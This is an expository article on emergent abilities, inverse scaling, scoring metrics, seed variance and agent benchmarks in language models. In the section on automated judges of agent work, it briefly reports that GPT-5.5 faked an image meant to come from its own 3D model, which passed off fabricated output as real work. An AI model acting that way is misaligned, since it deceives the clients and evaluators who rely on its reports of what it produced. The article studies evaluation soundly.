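On some tasks, larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. It drew 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes. Because entrants could test their ideas on GPT-3, the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the results were not specific to the GPT-3 series.

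Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. One asks for a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models more often preferred the familiar ending, "fonder". Another asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guessed, while larger ones leaned toward "dog", so they scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues attribute such results to a "distractor" task: the larger models had become good enough to answer the plain question but not to handle the negation. A score below chance can therefore be a sign that a model is applying a new ability to the wrong problem.

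Some declines are less dramatic than they look. On a logic task in the contest, most model series fell from nearly 100% accuracy to nearly 0%. But the correct answer to every question in that task was "Yes", so a modest shift in a model's preference for "Yes" or "No" could move its score from one extreme to the other. The contest also can't show how common inverse scaling is, because entrants looked for tasks that produced it. The organisers gave no first or second prizes, partly because many entries did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

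Several of the trends reversed when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. Scores fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still fell with size on four. Adding one worked example to the prompt made those four curves flat or U-shaped. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that only the largest models could ignore the distractor, though they did not test this. A recovery doesn't mean that a model has solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the six tasks the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones.

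Trends across smaller models can fail to predict how larger ones will perform. In one contest task, models judge whether a bet was wise after seeing examples in which every wise bet happened to win. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then reached 100% with GPT-4. On the altered quotations, however, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. In another task, models had to copy a sentence containing a command without obeying it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs, then declined as models became better at following instructions. A developer who tested only the smaller models would have expected performance to keep improving.

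Opposite trends can also cancel out. Berti and colleagues describe research in which, as models grow, scores on either easy or hard questions dip while scores on the other rise, so the average hardly changes. If accuracy rises from 50% to 70% on half the questions and falls from 50% to 30% on the other half, the overall score stays at 50%.

Inverse scaling persists in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems (3.9% to 11.3% of the items in each benchmark) on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models do worse than smaller ones. The smaller Llama models scored 48–68% on these problems, and the largest scored 41–54%. The gap is partly a result of selection, since the problems were chosen because larger models did worse on them, but its appearance in four separate model series is harder to explain by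 chance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea from training to reasoning, with tasks on which models become less accurate when they use more computing power to answer.

### What comparisons of released models can't separate

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than size. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as much text, so training the two took about the same computing power. McKenzie and colleagues warn that even comparisons by FLOPs can mislead, because developers divide computing power differently between model size and data. Wei and colleagues also wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability".

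The model size needed for arithmetic has since fallen. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5–100% on simple addition for open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic, while GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters solved two-digit sums only half the time. Scores also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model scored 4% on four-digit addition with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with many.

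Small gains are also easy to miss when scores are near chance. A model that knows the answers to 4% of the questions in a four-option test and guesses the rest will score 28% on average, against 25% for pure guessing. A hundred questions are too few to distinguish these reliably. One of the six tasks in Wei and colleagues' loss check had only 32 questions, so a single lucky guess moved the score by about 3 points.

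Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, addressed one of these differences. Developers increasingly use what they know about benchmarks to choose training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish this from cheating, since developers need not train on the test questions. To compare models fairly, they gave each one the same extra training on relevant examples before testing it. Newer models had appeared to make better use of computing power on MMLU, but after this adjustment old and new models followed the same curve, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. The sudden jumps largely vanished, including some that the choice of metric can't explain. This is the most direct evidence that part of the MMLU jump reflected how well models were prepared for the test. It doesn't show that the models would have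 done well without the extra training, and the original curves measured performance without it.

To get around the shortage of models, Ruan and colleagues (2024) pooled about 100 public models from many series in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They treated each series as having its own efficiency in turning computing power into ability. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Such a curve is flat at the start and steep in the middle, so a few widely spaced points on it can easily look like a jump.

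Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, after any further training by developers. An S-curve fitted this upper boundary well. Their method did not allow the curve to fall, but the smooth shape was not just an assumption, because a cruder version that used a separate value for each range of compute predicted later models slightly less well. The boundary changed little between generations of models on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising on difficult mathematics, so a curve fitted to older models would have underestimated the top scores of newer ones.

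Individual series of models can still jump when the boundary across thousands of models is smooth, because series that jump at different scales can blend into a gradual curve. Zhang and colleagues also found that pre-trained models often scored lower than others that had used less computing power. A developer can use the boundary to estimate what the best methods might achieve with a given amount of computing power, but the next model in a particular series may score well below that estimate.

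## How re-scoring the same outputs can create or remove a jump

A scaling curve depends on the metric as well as the models, so researchers can change its shape by scoring the same answers differently. Schaeffer and colleagues used this to challenge claims of emergent abilities, arguing that many published jumps came from metrics that make gradual improvement look sudden, and that small tests and wide gaps between model sizes exaggerated the effect.

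### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose that the loss on the tokens of correct answers falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law to illustrate this, though their argument doesn't depend on that exact formula:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Converting the loss back into a probability, as before, gives the chance p of getting one token right:

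p = e^(−loss(N))

Now take an answer that is L tokens long (L stands for length here, not loss) and score it by exact match. If every token has the same chance of being right, and an error in one doesn't affect the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is:

exact match ≈ p^L

A researcher could count the errors instead. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside additions and removals, the expected number is:

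wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The table compares the two metrics for short and long answers.

| Chance of getting a token right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 20 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.2 |

When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes 40% fewer token errors, but its exact-match score on 20-token answers stays below 0.1%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the same score from 12% to 82%.

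Suppose that a 1-billion-parameter model has a loss of 1.6 on these tokens, and that the loss halves each time the model becomes four times larger. At 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters, p is 20%, 45%, 67%, 82% and 90%. Exact match on five-token answers is 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. A researcher who had only the 1-, 4- and 256-billion-parameter models would see scores near zero for the first two and 61% for the third. Brando Miranda, who worked with Schaeffer on the paper, said in an interview about it that sharp jumps should appear even when the answer is a single token. In this example they don't, because the one-token score is p, which rises steadily.

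The loss in the example also falls far faster than the average loss on ordinary text. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, halving the average loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The calculation therefore explains jumps within a single model series only if the loss on a particular task's answers falls smoothly and much faster than the average. According to discussion slides from Stanford (2026), the whole argument requires an underlying scaling law.

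Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer may be only one token long. On a two-option question, if the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1 while the Brier score barely moves, from 0.26 to 0.24. But a test's overall score is an average over many questions, so it will jump only if many of them switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. If they switch at different sizes, the score will rise gradually even though each question is graded all-or-nothing.

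### When errors come in clusters

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that the chance of an error isn't constant. They assumed independence anyway because the resulting curves looked like the published ones, and they assumed a constant chance of error because modelling how errors depend on one another was beyond the scope of their paper. These assumptions matter because the average number of errors doesn't determine how many answers are completely right.

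A model with a per-token accuracy p of 0.7 makes an average of 1.5 errors in a five-token answer. If the errors fall independently, 17% of the answers will be perfect. If every answer contains one or two errors, none will be. If the model gets 70% of the answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, 70% will be perfect. A model could move from the second pattern to the third, perhaps because it had learned a method that either works or fails completely. Its exact-match score would then rise from 0% to 70%, but its average token edit distance would stay at 1.5 and not show the change. A smooth curve of average errors is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in the average, but weaker evidence against a sudden change in how the model solves the problem.

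### How many questions a test needs

A very low success rate is hard to distinguish from zero. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts scores zero on a hundred-question test about nine times in ten (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%). To have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, the tester needs about 3,000 questions. Measuring the rate to within about 20% takes about 25,000 questions.

Exact match makes improvement harder to detect because its scores are so low. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.7 produces about one perfect 20-token answer in 1,250. At 0.5, it produces about one in a million. Counting token errors gets more information from the same answers, since 100 five-token answers contain 500 tokens to check. Suppose a tester uses 100 such questions to compare a model with a per-token probability of 0.6 to one with 0.5. The expected difference in token edit distance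 is about 3.2 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The expected difference in exact match, 8% against 3%, is only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

A larger test can detect low success rates, but it doesn't straighten the curve. If three models of increasing size have true success rates of 0.03%, 2% and 61%, a perfect measurement will still show a steep rise, though it will also show that the smallest model can sometimes do the task.

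### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the most famous example, arithmetic in GPT-3. At the time, OpenAI offered public access to four models in the series, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers.

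Under exact match, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as models got larger. When the researchers re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the curves rose smoothly. They then generated more problems to measure accuracy more finely, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies for an answer of L tokens that are each correct with probability p, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

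The design's strength is that both curves come from the same outputs, so only the metric can account for the difference between them. Its main weakness is that a line through four points, the last two 26-fold apart in model size, will often look smooth. The match with answer length is better evidence for the theory, because the calculation predicted a specific pattern that might not have appeared.

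Partial credit may not measure the ability to add. A model that has learned only that a number near 4,000 plus a number near 3,000 gives a four-digit number starting with 7 will make fewer errors than one that writes random digits, although it can't add. Edit distance also treats all digits alike. If the correct answer is 7,385, then 7,386 and 2,385 both contain one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. A steady fall in edit distance shows that the answers are getting closer to the correct text, which can happen without the model steadily learning addition.

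### The metrics behind the BIG-Bench jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench because the other model series with reported jumps were private. They reasoned that a model's jump on a task should appear under every reasonable metric if it came from the model, whereas jumps that came from the scoring should be concentrated under a few strict metrics.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used a formula from the BIG-Bench project to look for jumps automatically. The formula divides the range of a series' scores by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes, and makes the result negative if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst one. Five models scoring 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, from smallest to largest, get an emergence score of 4, while scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 give an emergence score of 40. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's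 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Because the formula can only suggest a jump, the paper also checked Wei's hand-labelled list. The jumps on that list appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appear under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. This doesn't show that the metrics cause the jumps, because if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. A fair comparison scores the same task in several ways. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often does this, and that the jumps don't appear under the other metrics. They also tested LaMDA directly, since its outputs were available. When they took tasks on which LaMDA jumped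 under multiple-choice grade and re-scored its outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

Some jumps remain after re-scoring. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives examples of BIG-Bench tasks where metrics that award partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the ordinary score, and one where the loss has a large kink. A few examples of either outcome can't show that re-scoring would smooth every jump or that it would leave most in place.

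Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance. By their count, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model series. They estimate around a million combinations, but their figures multiply to 88,000. Either number is large enough for a few curves to look sudden by chance, especially when each has only a handful of points. Chance wouldn't explain a rise as large as GPT-3's in three-digit addition, which Brown and colleagues measured on 2,000 problems.

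### Making vision models appear to jump

If a harsh metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one in a field where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in computer vision because they knew of no claims of sudden new abilities there.

The researchers first tested small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric that counts an image as rebuilt only if its error is below a fixed cutoff. With some cutoffs, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly.

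In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the improvement looked abrupt when the metric required a network to get every character in a group right. For groups of ten, a network with 60% accuracy on single characters will score 0.6%, one with 90% accuracy will score 35%, and one with 99% accuracy will score 90%. The p^L formula is more reliable here than it is for sums because the images in a group are unrelated.

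These experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can create the appearance of a jump, but not that it caused the jumps in language models. The relevant evidence for that is the re-scored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote that their results did not rule out emergent abilities in large language models, and they accepted that some might appear abruptly because of a break in the scaling law itself.

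### Which metric is the right one

The most common objection to partial credit is that people usually want a fully correct answer. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, where the user wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary. Wei adds that researchers improve whatever their benchmarks reward, so the benchmarks should reward what people need.

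The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates the dispute with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and both measurements are accurate. The post argues that many real tasks resemble the hurdle, particularly those that involve reasoning, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. If a model gets each step of a 100-step argument right 95% of the time, it will complete the argument 0.6% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it will complete it 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time.

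Miranda replied, in the interview about the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, that people don't usually judge one another this way. A pupil who forgets to carry a 1 still gets some marks, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't do mathematics. He accepted that researchers often want to know accuracy, but said they should understand its drawbacks and look for metrics that measure something close to what they want but change less sharply. His co-author Sanmi Koyejo argued similarly in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, suggesting that researchers ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

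Partial credit makes sense in a school because the teacher wants to know what the pupil has learned so far, but a customer who is given a total needs it to be correct. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they knew of no research on whether people judge answers by a threshold. Employers sometimes judge work that way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

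Exact match is therefore a good measure of when a model becomes useful for sums, and its scores may well rise fast. But a fast rise doesn't show that something changed just as fast inside the model. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, rejects the dispute over metrics altogether. He considers an ability emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and researchers can't derive it from the behaviour of individual neurons. As with the stricter definition from Krakauer and colleagues, re-scoring outputs can't settle whether a model meets this one.

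### A smooth curve drawn afterwards

Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, called the metrics that produced jumps "very harsh judges" and said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming" (Stanford HAI, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, 2023). That prediction goes further than the experiments, since the researchers didn't forecast the score of an untested model.

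In an online discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that the BIG-Bench team chose accuracy and similar metrics before anyone knew how the curves would look. The smooth metrics came later and, in that commenter's view, were chosen to remove the jumps. Another noted that relabelling the vertical axis can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, but that this doesn't help predict where the curve will go next.

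A defender of the paper answered that partial credit is a natural idea and that researchers might have chosen it even if they had never heard of emergence. The defender added that the charge of fitting the metric to the result would become much weaker if researchers kept using token edit distance and the Brier score on new benchmarks and the curves stayed smooth. This test is reasonable because it fixes the metric in advance.

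Even a metric that passed this test might not help a developer much. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the work doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump or when, so the abilities are in that sense still unpredictable. A second commenter in the online discussion complained of not knowing what average loss corresponds to being able to rewrite a large program unaided. Windows on Theory argues more generally that people often don't know how to divide a hard task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it, so they can't measure p or raise it to the power L.

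When the parts are known, a developer could use the p^L formula to forecast a larger model's exact-match score by extrapolating p from small models. But a small error in p produces a larger error in the score. If the developer expects a p of 0.90 and the true value is 0.88 or 0.92, the score on 20-token answers will be 8% or 19% instead of 12%. Wei considered it an open question whether such forecasts could work, and wrote that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict the score that people care about. Researchers have since tried to make them, with mixed results.

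The formula also doesn't explain scores that fall and then recover, like the U-shaped curves described earlier, which Wei considers a great example of emergence. If p rises steadily, p^L rises too, so the metric can change the curve's shape but can't make it go down. When a larger model does worse because it follows a familiar phrase and ignores the instruction, the probability of the right answer has fallen, so the assumption that p improves smoothly was wrong for that task.

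By September 2024 Schaeffer was more cautious. Asked about emergent abilities in an interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), he said that "the jury is definitely still out". He now said the paper's biggest lesson was that anyone who wants to predict a model's capabilities has to consider together how the model improves, which metric is used to score it, and how much test data there is.

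### Pass-or-fail tests of AI agents

The same problem affects tests of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. Many of these tests record only whether the agent completed the task. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay or as samples of their work, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

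In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By November 2026, the best rate was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. On a graph, this increase looks like the jumps in arithmetic. If a project had 20 parts that all had to be right, and each had the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 83% to 96% would be enough to produce the whole increase.

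Mazeika and colleagues also used a less strict metric, so their results partly show whether such a metric would have revealed steady progress. Judges compared the work of two agents on the same project and said which came closer to satisfying the client. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, which work much like Chatbot Arena's scores, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000.

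| Agent, October 2025 | Automation rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

The automation rates amount to six successes for Manus and two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, too few to rank them with confidence. The Elo ratings use every project, including those that both agents failed. A 98-point gap means judges should prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. The ratings also put ChatGPT agent third, although it was fifth by automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally had higher Elo ratings, so the ratings showed progress while automation rates were near zero.

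Scale AI's public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still describes the Elo method but ranks newer agents by automation rate alone. Without Elo ratings for these agents, nobody can check whether the graded score rose evenly while the automation rate rose sharply. Converting the published rates into odds makes the recent rise look less abrupt than it does in percentage points. The odds rose about sevenfold between October 2025 and July 2026, when the best rate was 15.8%, and nearly fourfold in the next four months. But this conversion only changes the scale and adds no information about the projects that failed.

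The test conditions also changed. According to Scale AI, agents originally had a budget of up to $30 per project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's report of the July results, describes budgets of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. It also describes better software tools and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it was satisfactory. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from these changes, but the published rates don't show how much.

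The July results also count against the simplest version of the p^L explanation. If projects were chains of equally difficult steps, agents should fail more often on longer projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly with the time a human had needed. Agents finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear. Human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs, so the finding doesn't rule out that many small requirements must all be met. For the same reason, a developer can't estimate L from how long the job takes a person.

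Partial credit for this kind of work is difficult to design. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Some benchmarks still publish both a pass rate and a graded score. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9% and a graded score of 77.4%, while GPT-6 Astra has 42.6% and 73.1%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both pass 43.4% of the tasks, but their graded scores are 74.4% and 71.6%. These models all score well above the floor, so we can't tell from these figures whether the graded score would have given an earlier warning.

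Changing the judge can create a jump, just as changing the metric can. Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, close to the 3.3% that humans had passed. On two newer models, the automated judge was much more lenient than humans. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The automated judge ranked the models almost exactly as humans did, but it put GPT-5.5's pass rate at about six times that of the earlier agents, when human evaluation put it at about twice. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

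## Sudden changes in controlled training runs

Released models differ in more than size, so comparing them can't show what made a score jump. Researchers who train models themselves can keep the data and method fixed, test many checkpoints and repeat the run. This is expensive, so most models in these studies are small.

### Scores plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The main three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint saved about every 43 billion tokens. The researchers tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Checkpoints with the same loss had about the same scores,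 whether they came from a small model late in training or a large one early in training. When they plotted the scores against computing power, the three models followed different curves on most tasks.

On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K math problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the pre-training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pre-training loss lack and models with lower loss have.

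This definition can account for the older thresholds in model size. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N:

L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here L_∞ is the floor on the loss, and N₀ and α are constants. An ability with a loss threshold η then appears once N reaches N₀ × (η − L_∞)^(−1/α). The definition also explains how a small model trained on more text can have an ability that a larger, older model lacked.

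Du and colleagues used 14,042 MMLU questions, so the standard error of a score near 25% is only about 0.4 percentage points. The flat stretch is therefore not a result of too few questions. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report by other developers on an Italian and English model, also describes MMLU scores close to 25% at early checkpoints, while a measure based on the loss kept improving.

### Whether the turning point survives a continuous metric

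Du and colleagues re-scored the MMLU and C-Eval results with two continuous metrics to test the argument that all-or-nothing grading creates the jumps. One was the probability that the model gives the correct option, averaged over the questions. The other was the Brier score, in a form for questions with several options:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²

In this formula, N is the number of questions, pᵢⱼ is the probability the model assigns to option j on question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if option j is correct and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

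Both metrics turned at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but Du and colleagues showed that this needn't be the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time and has a Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability, and the models didn't score below 0.75 until their loss crossed the threshold.

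Du and colleagues made the same objection about the four BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. They concluded that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks. This conclusion assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the size of the scores.

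All-or-nothing grading therefore can't be the whole explanation for the MMLU results, but defenders of the metric-based explanation still have good replies. After the threshold, the scores climb gradually rather than jump. The continuous metrics measure only how well a model picks among the options in the required format, so if a model knows some answers but hasn't learned to give them as a letter, its probabilities may look like guesses. The experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues supports this reply, since MMLU accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale once every model had practised on similar questions. For the math problems, Du and colleagues reported only exact match, so the turning point there could still come from the metric.

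The loss threshold of 2.2 isn't a general warning sign either. Du and colleagues note that loss depends on the token vocabulary and the mix of training text, so developers can't compare it directly between model series. The researchers also couldn't check the threshold on Pythia, a series of open models with public checkpoints, because even the largest Pythia model scores no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

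### Identical set-ups with different results

A number called the seed determines a training run's random initial parameters and the random order of its data. Scaling curves usually show one run at each model size, which is reliable only if another seed would have given a similar result.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this by training 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. The researchers trained them on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped abruptly, but the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

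Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 2%, and that 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The average score rises from 28% to 55%, although no individual run scores close to either figure. A developer who trains one model at each size will see one of four combinations of success and failure.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
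| Fails | Succeeds | 42% | A sudden jump |
| Fails | Fails | 28% | No ability at either size |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 18% | No change |
| Succeeds | Fails | 12% | A larger model doing worse |

Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, averaged over the test. The two groups were still visible, which is evidence against the idea that a suitable metric will always reveal gradual change. Some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, or with two attention heads (the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on) per layer, but the most common score across runs jumped only at larger sizes. This suggests that a jump should not be treated as the size at which an ability becomes possible.

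On a counting task, the average score across all runs fell and then recovered as models became wider, while the average among successful runs kept rising. The dip came from a change in the share of runs that succeeded. Some of the U-shaped curves described earlier could have the same cause, but nobody has trained enough copies of a model like PaLM to find out.

Even for a much smaller language model, 80 full training runs would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model with 500 million parameters, randomised its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and continued training each copy on news mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that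 level with only 10% MMLU.

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near 0% isn't producing valid answers. Much of the split is therefore between copies that had learned the answer format and copies that hadn't, which is little evidence of differences in knowledge. The copies also shared nearly all their parameters at the start, so complete training runs might vary more or less than these copies did.

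Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, but a network can instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Every training question fit both rules. Most runs with six-layer networks scored 100% on new sentences for which the two rules give different questions, and some scored 0%. Both kinds of network get nearly everything right on sentences like those in training, so a developer who tested only on those would have thought them equally good.

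### Jumps during a single run

Abilities can also appear suddenly as one model trains. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) followed ten Pythia training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some runs of smaller models never did. The rest learned it at widely varying times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

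The researchers tracked a continuous metric, the probability of the correct token. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart. They then copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Copying the patterns of just the 16 most influential heads restored most of the ability, which is good evidence that the earlier model lacked those patterns. But each main test used a single prompt, and the timing varied slightly between prompts, so a benchmark with hundreds of different questions would show a slower rise.

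Averaging the loss over all examples also hides such changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the change in loss into components and grouped the examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In models trained on arithmetic and on English text, they found groups that improved abruptly while the total loss fell smoothly. A developer could use this method to find sudden changes without designing a test for each ability, but would still have to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

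### Grokking and hidden progress

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported a more extreme kind of delay, called grokking. Small networks scored 100% on their training examples while still doing badly on new ones. Long afterward, their score on new examples rose sharply.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler puzzle that also produces sudden learning. A network is given strings of, say, 50 bits and must predict whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It has to learn which positions matter, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A guess based on two of the right positions and one wrong one is no more accurate than a coin toss. In most of the networks they tried, the error stayed close to 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero.

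During the flat stretch, training gradually strengthens the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for the relevant positions. Barak and colleagues found that the distance between the weights and their starting values grew steadily throughout this period. If the network were searching at random instead, a few lucky runs should finish almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised network, the error is at least 49% for almost all the time before success.

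This differs from GPT-3's arithmetic, where giving partial credit for the same outputs smoothed the curve. Here the loss stays flat too, so re-scoring the answers wouldn't reveal the progress, which is visible only inside the network. Researchers use the term "progress measure" for a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour.

### A worked case: addition on a clock of 113 hours

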